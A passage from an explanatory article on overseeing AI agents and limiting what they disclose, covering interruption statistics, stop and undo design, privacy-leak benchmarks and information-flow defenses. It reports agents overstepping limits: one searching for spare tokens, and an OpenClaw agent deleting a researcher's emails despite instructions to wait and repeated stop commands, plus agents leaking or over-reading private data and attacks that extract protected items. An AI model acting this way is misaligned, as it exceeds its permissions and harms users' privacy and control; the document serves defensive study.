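This fits the shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

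Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have stopped an agent from overreaching, but the interruption rate mostly measures how much people steer the agent, so it's weak evidence that they would catch a harmful action.

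Long turns also make it harder for people to watch an agent's work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, and 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access. The agent in Anthropic's incident log should have made such a request instead of searching for spare tokens. Anthropic warns that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

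The same study sampled nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where the work is hardest to check. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the researcher whose agent ignored "confirm before acting". In February 2026, she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. But in her real inbox, it began deleting messages. Yue wrote that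 she couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that Yue's repeated commands to stop failed, and that she blamed context compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a shorter version. By her account, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

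The evidence comes mainly from Yue's own posts, but she had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and the failure she described is a known weakness of long conversations. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds" in an AI-generated summary, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails.

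The problem probably didn't appear in the test inbox because that inbox was too small for compaction to remove the instruction. Good behaviour in a small trial is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will handle a large job. Software could help by restoring important instructions after each compaction, but read-only access would have been safer.

### What a stop has to reach

A "stop" typed into the chat may not reach the model until the current step ends, and the model may continue even after receiving it. A stop button should instead act on the software that runs the agent's loop.

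Ending the agent's loop doesn't cancel the messages and requests it has already sent. A sent email is already in someone else's inbox, and if the agent asked a mail service to delete 1,000 messages in a single request, the service may keep deleting them after the agent has stopped. Any helper agents working on parts of the job will also continue unless the software keeps track of them and stops them too. A scheduled task can start the job again the next morning.

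When a user stops an agent, the software should probably block new tool calls first, including those from helpers, then cancel any requests still waiting, and only then shut the agents down. It should finish by listing which actions went through, because stopping a task halfway can cause new problems. For example, if an agent has cancelled Thursday's dentist appointment but not yet booked the new one, the user has no appointment.

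The user also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's own app. They may be able to do this from any device by removing the agent's access in the mail account's security settings. If the agent uses a signed-in browser, the user may also have to end that session. With this option, Yue might not have had to run to her computer.

### What can be undone

Some methods make undo unnecessary. An agent can leave a draft for the user to send, or the software can hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. Delayed sending works only if the user checks during those ten minutes, so it helps little with work done overnight.

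For files, the software can take a snapshot of a folder (a copy of everything in it) before the agent starts, and restore it later. Restoring a snapshot also removes good work done since. If an agent damages a shared spreadsheet at two o'clock, a colleague adds figures at three, and the user restores the snapshot at four, the colleague's figures disappear too. A version history that can reverse a single edit avoids this, as long as later edits don't depend on the bad one. In either case, the agent must not be able to delete the saved copies.

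Users can at best offset an agent's actions in the outside world. A shop may refund a purchase and a hotel may cancel a booking, perhaps for a fee, but there is no comparable remedy once the agent has disclosed information such as Robb's address.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible, but long jobs involve many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, irreversible calls cluster in certain kinds of work, such as emailing customers. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where restoring an old version is often easy, so the share is probably higher for agents that handle mail and shopping.

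### Clearing out 2,000 messages

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old newsletters, receipts and notifications from a mailbox. The agent selects 2,000 messages, but the user wants to keep 20 of them (1%), including a warranty. At five messages a second, the agent would finish in under seven minutes. It can either delete the messages permanently or move them to an archive folder that the mail software empties after 30 days.

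| Event | Permanent deletion | 30-day archive |
|---|---|---|
| The user stops the agent after two minutes | 600 messages are gone, about 6 of them wanted | 600 messages are in the folder and can go straight back |
| The user needs the warranty on day 10 | It is gone | It is in the folder |
| The user needs the warranty on day 45 | It is gone | It is gone unless the user rescued it earlier |
| The agent also unsubscribed from mailing lists | The requests have gone out | The requests have gone out |

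The archive is clearly better, but 30 days is too short to catch most of the mistakes. If the user has a 1 in 60 chance of needing any given message on any given day, the chance of needing it within 30 days is 1 − (59/60)³⁰, or about 40%. The user would discover about 8 of the 20 mistakes in time and lose the other 12 messages. With a 180-day archive, they would discover about 19. However, a longer archive also gives another agent or a thief more time to read old mail.

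Checking the folder before it empties would help more than waiting. A user who looks at 100 random messages has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 mistakes. A list of senders is quicker to read and probably more effective, since the 2,000 messages might come from only 80 addresses, and a landlord would stand out among the shops. The mail software could send that list on day 25, with a button to keep everything from a given sender.

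The agent should have permission to move messages but not to delete them or empty the archive folder. Otherwise, an agent that loses its instructions partway through a task, as Yue's apparently did, could delete the archive as well as the inbox.

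## Measuring what agents disclose to others

Before developers give an agent access to a real inbox, they need to know how often it discloses too much. Researchers measure this with staged tests. They give the agent a task, a store of invented personal data and someone to write to. They decide beforehand which items that person should receive, then count the leaks and the completed tasks.

### A test with ten items

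Suppose a user asks an agent to email a plumber and arrange Thursday's boiler repair. The agent can search the user's mail and calendar, where testers have planted ten items, three of which the plumber needs.

| Item | Needed? | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | Yes | Sent | Sent |
| What is wrong with the boiler | Yes | Sent | Sent |
| When the user will be at home | Yes | Sent | Not sent |
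| Thursday's therapy appointment | No | Sent | Not sent |
| Dates of the family holiday | No | Sent | Not sent |
| Bank balance | No | Not sent | Not sent |
| Salary | No | Not sent | Not sent |
| Partner's diagnosis | No | Not sent | Not sent |
| Daughter's school | No | Not sent | Not sent |
| A quarrel with a neighbour | No | Not sent | Not sent |

Agent A writes that the user will be back from therapy by two and wants the job finished before the family goes away on Saturday. The plumber can come, so the task succeeds, but the agent leaks two of the seven protected items (29%). Agent B leaks nothing but doesn't say when the user will be home, so the task fails.

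Most published tests count a task as leaking if even one protected item gets out. Suppose the testers run 100 tasks like this one:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed | 90 | 40 |
| Tasks with a leak | 30 | 10 |
| Completed tasks with a leak | 29 | 10 |
| Leak rate, all tasks | 30% | 10% |
| Leak rate, completed tasks only | 32% | 25% |
| Completed without a leak | 61% | 30% |

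Agent B looks three times as private by the usual leak rate, but much of that difference comes from not finishing the work. An agent that never sent a message would have a leak rate of 0%. The last row is probably the most useful to someone choosing between the two agents, although a person with a dangerous secret might still reasonably choose Agent B.

People could also disagree with the testers' list. Some would mention the holiday to get a firm deadline, while others would never tell a tradesman when the house will be empty.

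### What models say and what they send

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 scenarios built from American privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers. Each scenario specifies the five elements of contextual integrity. GPT-4 expanded each one into a short story and then into a log of an agent's tool calls. The log stops just before the final message, which the model under test writes. In one scenario, John's calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter, and the agent has to email John's manager.

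The researchers also asked each model directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. GPT-4 gave the expected answer 98% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 99.8%. But when the models wrote the messages, GPT-4 leaked the information in 26% of scenarios and Claude 3 Sonnet in 38%. Instructing the models to protect privacy lowered those rates by less than two percentage points.

This gap between the norms models state and the norms they follow is real, but it is less clear-cut than the test makes it appear. The expected answer was always "no", so a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. The question also identifies the sensitive item, whereas an agent writing an email has to notice it unprompted. Many people who reviewed AI-drafted messages had the same trouble, accepting details that they later rated as harmful.

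*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and the programming site GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks included a chat or email thread with the facts the agent needed and private ones it didn't. GPT-4o leaked private facts in 36% of tasks and GPT-4o mini in 46%. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked them in 10%, but it completed only 35% of its tasks.

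A longer privacy prompt, with worked examples of what to leave out, cut GPT-4o's leak rate to 8.5%, while its completion rate fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. With the prompt, the number of forum-post tasks on which at least one model leaked fell from 89 to 18 out of 96, but the number for GitLab comments rose from 10 to 11 out of 20.

*AgentDAM* also compares models' answers with their behaviour, and the result is more mixed than the paper suggests. Its comparison table seems to mistakenly use task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. Using the privacy scores from the main results, GPT-4o gave the right answer 92% of the time but protected the information in 64% of tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both measures, and the two Llama models protected the information more often than they gave the right answer.

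### Newer models on the same scenarios

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, turned 389 of the *PrivacyLens* scenarios into tasks on working email, chat, calendar and document services. The agent has to find the information itself, instead of picking up a log that someone else wrote. These are the shares of tasks with a leak:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Privacy prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% |
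| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 46.5% | 44.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% |

The prompt lowered the average from 46.8% to 43.0%. It was a general request to be careful, without the worked examples in *AgentDAM*, which may be why it had so little effect. A separate check on outgoing messages lowered the average to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness on average.

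The tests behind GPT-5.4's 33% and GPT-4's 26% used different judges and gave the agents different work, so the higher figure doesn't show that models have got worse. Both tests also used situations chosen because they were likely to cause a leak, so an agent should leak much less often on ordinary errands.

Lahjouji and Colaco found no test that covers all the kinds of data an agent handles, from databases to memory, under one privacy policy. The later *AgentPrivArena* comes closer, but it covers only one agent working for one user, in text.

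### Reading more than the task needs

In the plumber example, Agent B may have read all ten items before sending two. A test that checks only the email would miss this, even though anything the agent has read can leak later.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked what every tool call returned in 1,182 tasks. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which includes a national identity number and a home address. Other tasks test whether the agent opens a spreadsheet with the same name as the requested document, or loads a patient's full history when the user asked only about today.

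All ten models took in sensitive data they didn't need. GPT-5.1 did so in 21% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the lowest rate at 7%, but it completed only 54% of its tasks. Counting only completed tasks changes these rates by less than two percentage points, so unfinished tasks explain little of the difference. More capable models generally took in more unneeded data, though GPT-5.1 was a partial exception. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

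A privacy instruction that listed the kinds of excess to avoid reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 36%. Warnings inside the data, such as "confidential", did not reliably help. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, five of the ten models gave away protected facts more often in cases with warnings than in cases without them. But the two sets contained different cases, so something other than the warnings may have caused the difference.

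Part of the trouble may be that agents can't easily tell which source is intrusive. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) built 55 tasks in which three sources hold the same fact the agent needs. For example, an agent booking a ride from the airport can find out the user's arrival terminal by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page, or opening the user's travel account, which also contains passport details.

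Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, opened the confidential source in an average of 30% of successful runs, although they never needed to. The figure rose to 45% when the user was unavailable. Telling them the task was urgent made almost no difference.

| Guidance | Runs that opened the confidential source |
|---|---:|
| None | 30% |
| Instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | About 29% |
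| A label on each source: minimal, low or extreme intrusiveness | About 24% |
| Both | About 15% |

The instruction gives the agent a goal and the labels show how to meet it, so it makes sense that they work better together. Developers could add such labels to connectors with little work, but the labels must be honest, and a company that wants agents to use its connector has a reason to choose "low". The labels also rate asking the user as the least intrusive option. That is right for privacy, but an agent that always asked would soon cause approval fatigue.

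### Leaks inside a team of agents

Some systems split a job between agents. A coordinator asked to book a medical appointment might pass part of the job to a worker that verifies the patient's insurance. The coordinator could send the worker the patient's entire medical file without any unnecessary details appearing in its final message.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) recorded these internal messages in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario held 29 sensitive fields, and the task required three of them. The study ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as single agents and in pairs.

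| Where the data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---:|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a pair | 27.2% |
| Messages within a pair | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by a pair | 46.7% |

Pairs therefore sent less to the outside but shared a great deal internally. In 41.7% of runs, the internal channels leaked but the final output didn't. These made up about 60% of all runs with any leak, and a check on the final output would have missed them all. In a smaller set of tests, a privacy prompt cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 19% but barely changed internal leaks, which went from 31% to 29%.

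In *AgentLeak*, an internal message leaks data if it includes any field the worker didn't need, even when both agents serve the same user on the same computer and nobody else sees the message. This strict reading of data minimisation seems right when the worker belongs to another company or when staff can read the logs, and excessive otherwise.

The internal rate is also uncertain. El Yagoubi and colleagues report rates of 28% to 35% in tests of four agent frameworks without attacks, and attribute the higher overall figure to the attacks in the main experiment. But the main experiment's runs without attacks still had a rate of 69.3%. The study provides good evidence that internal leaks are common and easy to miss, but not a reliable estimate of their rate.

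### Training a model to leave things out

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected judgements from 599 people on pairs of messages written by agents. Each person marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and which message was better. The researchers then tested other models on 200 of the scenarios. Each pair of figures shows the result with an ordinary prompt, then with a privacy prompt.

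| Model | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |

The prompt helped all three, though Claude Opus 4.7 made more omissions as its leaks fell. These rates are again higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which other models had leaked.

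Most of the individual failures are mundane. When asked to request a grant for a health fair, GPT-5.5 included the charity's bank balance. Claude Opus 4.7 included children's malnutrition measurements in an email to a logistics officer who needed only names, family sizes and registration numbers. Far more dangerously, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that an employee was in a safehouse under police protection when asked to give only a high-level reason for his absence.

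Tamber and colleagues also used the human judgements to train three small models by reinforcement learning. Each model writes four messages for the same task. A judge model, which is given the annotators' comments on two earlier messages, compares the four in pairs and scores each comparison from −2 to +2. Training then makes the higher-rated messages more likely.

Without a minimum length, this process could teach a model that almost empty messages are safest. The researchers therefore set the minimum at half the average length of the two earlier messages and subtracted up to four points if a message was shorter. If the earlier messages averaged 120 words, the minimum would be 60, and a 30-word message would lose two points.

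They compared this method with two alternatives. The results for Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, show why the choice of reward matters:

| Training | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Reward based on lists of allowed and forbidden phrases | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward from a model trained to predict people's judgements | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
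| Reward from a judge that reads people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The first two rewards reduced leaks partly by making the model say less. A model can also get around a phrase list by disclosing the same fact in different words. Only the judge with the comments cut leaks without adding omissions. The gain carried over to *PrivacyLens*, where the trained model's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3% and its helpfulness rose slightly. The trained model still handled only a third of the *PrivacyAlign* scenarios properly, about half of GPT-5.5's share. Nobody has published the same experiment on a large model.

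### When the judges are wrong

Nearly all these leak rates come from language models that read the agents' messages and decide what counts as a leak. Four such judges, from Google and OpenAI, often disagreed about the same messages in *PrivacyAlign*. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

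The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On leaks, the automated judges averaged 0.47 on their own and 0.71 when they could read people's comments on other messages for the same task. These comments therefore make automated scoring steadier, but someone has to collect them for every scenario.

A score can also be wrong because the list of protected items is bad, even if the judge applies it perfectly. In one *PrivacyLens* scenario, a user asks the agent to email a fertility clinic with the details the clinic needs for a consultation. The list includes the dates she is available, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history, so the judge marks an agent down for leaking when it does exactly what she asked.

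Mistakes like this in the *PrivacyLens* lists probably inflate the leak rates of helpful agents. When Tamber and colleagues ran the benchmark, GPT-5.5 leaked in 39.8% of scenarios, but some of those disclosures may have served the user well. Wang and Zhang copied the same lists into *AgentPrivArena*, so their figures have the same problem. They take the majority verdict of three judge models, which guards against one model's quirks but doesn't correct errors in the lists. They had not yet compared these verdicts with human judgments.

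### People who want different things

Better judges wouldn't settle every case, because people disagree too. In *PrivacyAlign*, two annotators reading the same message disagreed 22% of the time about whether it leaked information (κ = 0.56). For omissions, κ was only 0.12, mostly because annotators rarely marked them, which makes chance agreement high. They marked omissions in 16.5% of messages, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72% of the time. The annotators actually agreed 76% of the time, which gives a κ of (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724), or about 0.12.

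An agent trained on the average of these judgements will be too open for some users and too guarded for others. All the annotators spoke English, and norms may differ more across cultures than within that group.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, tested whether models can follow one user's preferences. In their example of a hotel booking, mentioning a disability could get the guest a more suitable room. Some guests would want the agent to mention it, while others would rather keep it private.

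In the test, the agent may share an item only if it suits the task and the user's policy allows it. The strictest of the four policies permits only the user's name. The others permit contact details, health information, or tastes and hobbies. Because the item must also suit the task, a user who allows health information can have the agent tell a doctor about an allergy without also telling an employer.

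Two small models made opposite errors when given the policy in the prompt. Under the strictest policy, Qwen2.5 7B withheld 74% of what it should have shared and disclosed 2% of what it should have withheld, while Gemma 3 4B withheld only 6% and disclosed 35%. When asked to reason step by step first, Qwen wrongly withheld only 5% but wrongly disclosed 22%.

The researchers also looked at items that suit the task but that the user's policy forbids. On average, Qwen made the same decision with the policy as without it in 51% of these cases, and Gemma in 74%. They call this ignoring the policy, which is slightly too strong for Qwen, because Qwen withheld most items, and a decision also counts as unchanged when the model would have withheld the item anyway.

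Kim and colleagues then tried adjusting the models' internal activity. Small classifiers use the activity in parts of the network to predict whether the model should answer or refuse, and the software pushes that activity towards the predicted decision. Under the strictest policy, this cut Gemma's improper disclosures from 35% to 10% without increasing its refusals. Qwen's excessive refusals fell from 74% to 33%. The researchers did not test larger models, which may follow a written policy much better. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial agent don't have.

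## Restricting data flows with software outside the model

Training and privacy prompts reduce leaks, but the model still decides what to disclose, and anyone who writes to the agent can try to influence that decision. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a detailed prompt that told an agent to verify who was asking and get consent before sharing anything. The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of protected items under older attacks, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new ones, none of which used prompt injection or tampered with the agent's tools.

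They say this happens because the check and the attack both work through the text the model reads. If the model doesn't recognise a request as a privacy matter, it never runs the check. Some developers therefore limit what the model receives, or have other software inspect what it tries to send. That software may include its own language model, which the outside party can't talk to.

### Giving the agent only what the task needs

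AirGapAgent, a design from Google researchers, uses two models. When a user asks it to book a restaurant table, one model selects the user data needed for the booking, such as a name and phone number. This model receives the user's request but none of the restaurant's messages. The other model exchanges messages with the restaurant and receives only the selected data, so the restaurant can't manipulate it into revealing other data, such as a diagnosis. When a genuine request requires more data, as when a doctor asks about exercise habits, the system can refer the question to the user.

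*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with an agent that held all the user's data. The tests used invented people and tasks such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment.

| Model and design | Needed facts shared | Private facts protected | Private facts protected under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini Ultra, all data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
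| GPT-4, all data | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The protection under attack is impressive, and the reason it works doesn't depend on the models' age. With Gemini Ultra, it reduced the share of needed facts provided by about ten percentage points, and each missing fact could stall a booking. Gemini Ultra also wrote the answer key, which probably inflates its scores.

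The design guarantees only that an outsider can't extract data the first model left out. That model can still select the wrong data, especially when the request is vague. Even without an attack, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6% when the model received only a general area, such as scheduling, instead of the specific task. A user who says "sort out my trip" would get less protection than one who says "book a table for two on Friday".

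The test also stored each person's data as a list of separate facts. In a real inbox, one email might contain both a flight time and a diagnosis, and a filter that can only pass or withhold whole emails would either reveal the diagnosis or withhold the flight time.

### Blurring and masking

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) criticizes all-or-nothing filters for the same reason. Their software rewrites personal data before the agent reads it, so that a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". A second filter converts messages from the other party's agent into fixed fields, such as a price or a date, and ordinary software discards anything that doesn't fit.

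In travel-planning tests with GPT-5, attempts to extract private data succeeded 88.5% of the time without the filters, 29.3% with blurring alone and 7.8% with both filters. The agent covered 96.6% of the required parts of the task without the filters and 95.6% with both. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, coverage fell further, from 90.5% to 86.7%.

The small loss is encouraging, but these filters need rules for each kind of task. A language model wrote the rules from earlier conversations in the same benchmark, so they suited the tests unusually well. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked private data in 16.8% of attacks across travel, insurance and property. An agent for miscellaneous errands would also need rules for errands nobody has recorded yet.

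Masking replaces a detail with a placeholder such as "[NAME1]", and the software can restore the real name once the model has written its text. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much of a prompt can be masked without making the answer much worse. Its software started with the most heavily masked version and revealed a little at a time until the answer was about as good as the answer to the original prompt.

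GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details in everyday prompts. Another 8.6% could be made vaguer, and only 5.7% had to stay unchanged. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, needed 69.7% of them unchanged. Small models can run on the user's own device, where there is less need for masking, while the models that tolerate masking best usually run on a company's computers.

The experiment measures what is possible, but it isn't a usable privacy tool because finding the right amount of masking involved showing the model the original prompt. When models had to predict what they could do without, they usually kept too much, tending to blur details they could have deleted.

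### Rewriting tool calls

An agent may need a detail for one tool and then send it to another tool that doesn't need it. Suppose a user asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The agent needs the hospital's name to find its location, but the weather service needs only the city. If the agent sends the full address, it reveals something about the user's health to the service.

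In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained unnecessary personal data. A privacy prompt lowered this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model.

Their software, also called ToolMinimize, sits between the agent and its tools. It looks for personal details in each call and uses the tool's published list of inputs to work out which fields matter. It then removes a detail, makes it less specific, substitutes a made-up value or shortens it, for example by rounding map coordinates. Each detail has a privacy cost:

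cost = sensitivity × exposure × necessity.

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the software changes the location to "New York, NY", the total drops to 0.

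Across 307 calls by three models, ToolMinimize cut the total cost by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call still had valid inputs. But when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the software had removed the addresses.

The reduction also applies only to details the software detected. The software's standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding a name-recognition tool raised this to 73.9%. The software also needlessly rewrote 10% of harmless requests, and it doesn't consult the user.

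Email is a bigger gap because the standard version treats an email's body as necessary, leaving the text unchanged and counting no privacy loss. An optional extra uses a language model to check whether the task needs each detail in the body. This works much better but adds about 0.8 seconds to a call, compared with under 2 milliseconds for the standard version.

### How information-flow control works

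Unlike ToolMinimize, which checks what an outgoing message contains, information-flow control checks where the contents came from. Software labels data when the agent's tools retrieve it, carries the labels over to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before a tool runs. Dorothy Denning published the basic mathematics of this approach in 1976.

A secrecy label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, only people allowed to read both may read the result, z:

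readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The software permits a transfer only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

A trust label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the software checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. This rule targets prompt injection, while the secrecy rule limits where data can go even if an injection succeeds.

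Suppose a user asks an agent to check in for a flight and then post a review of a hotel. The user's data has these labels:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Passport number | User, airline |
| Flight times | User, airline, hotel |
| Notes about the room | Anyone |
| Trip summary made from all three | User, airline |

The agent can send the passport number to the airline, but the software blocks it from sending the number to the review site. The block applies whatever reason the agent gives, and whether the number is in a message, a form or an attachment.

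The trip summary inherits the strictest combination of labels, so it can't go to the review site either, even if it mentions only a quiet room and a closed pool. The software can't determine which inputs influenced a sentence that a language model wrote, so it treats all of them as influences.

For the same reason, once the passport number enters the agent's conversation, everything the agent writes afterwards carries the number's label. The agent can still post the review if the software keeps the number out of the conversation and a separate model writes the review from the room notes alone.

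### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES handles this by storing restricted data in variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also have an isolated model, which has no tools, read the contents and store its answer in another variable. If the agent reads a variable itself, its conversation takes on the label of the contents.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without label checks, an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o fell for 152 prompt injections. With them, neither it nor FIDES fell for any, after the researchers had discounted a few cases that they thought the benchmark had misjudged. The checks made it much harder to finish the work, even when nobody was attacking:

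| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the envelopes properly. The newer o1 model raised FIDES's travel score to 68%, so today's models would probably lose less. Other tasks fail because the policy is working as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against acting on untrusted text has to block.

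The zero is also partly due to the setup, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer labelling a real inbox doesn't know the attacks in advance.

FIDES can guarantee explicit secrecy, which means that if an agent takes the same steps with two copies of a user's data that differ only in their secrets, it must write the same things to public places. The guarantee doesn't cover secrets that the choice of steps reveals. For example, an agent that contacts a cancer clinic only after a positive test reveals the result by making contact. Timing and message length can also reveal secrets. Costa and colleagues consider closing these gaps too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use a public tool again.

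The guarantee also assumes correct labels, honest tools and a trustworthy user.

### PRUDENTIA

When the software blocks an action, it can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES, is designed to reduce how often the user is asked. It tells the agent about the labels and rules so that the agent can plan around them, and it requires the agent to give a reason before opening an envelope.

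The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user vouches for the email, the agent asks one question instead of ten. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the agent may carry it out without asking for approval.

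On AgentDojo with the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed a total of 19.2 user decisions on average across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES 75.7%. PRUDENTIA therefore asked roughly one question for every four tasks it completed, which seems tolerable. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

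Kolluri and colleagues counted the questions but had no human participants answer them. They assumed that users would answer correctly, which the evidence on approval prompts gives little reason to expect.

For privacy, the rule on outgoing messages matters more than the number of questions. In these tests, a message could go out if its recipients were allowed to read it or if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send it. An agent that had read nothing untrusted could therefore send the passport number to the review site, because the rule treats the transfer as something the user wanted. The rule stops an attacker from stealing the number, but it doesn't stop the agent from carelessly including it. To protect against ordinary oversharing, a developer has to check every time that the recipients are allowed to read the message.

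### Labels for keeping secrets

FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, targets disclosure more directly. Each protected record is labeled with its owner and the people who may receive it, and a summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on. Ordinary software intercepts each attempt to write or share data, allowing it if the owner trusts the recipient and stopping it if the owner has blocked them.

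For most recipients, who are neither, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records the agent has read and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". If the message is blocked, the agent can ask the records' owner for consent. The owner may not be the agent's user, so this is one of the few designs in which the agent consults the person whose information would be shared.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. That is a large exception, but FlowSeal leaked only 0% to 3.3% of protected items across eight kinds of attack. The three new attacks extracted 0.5% to 2.3%, compared with 43.8% to 75.6% from the agent with the detailed prompt.

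FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the five prompt-based defences completed 75.9%, but it leaked up to 54.7% of protected items. Runs with FlowSeal were about 37% slower than runs with no defence.

To find out how much the checking model contributed, the researchers replaced it with a fixed answer:

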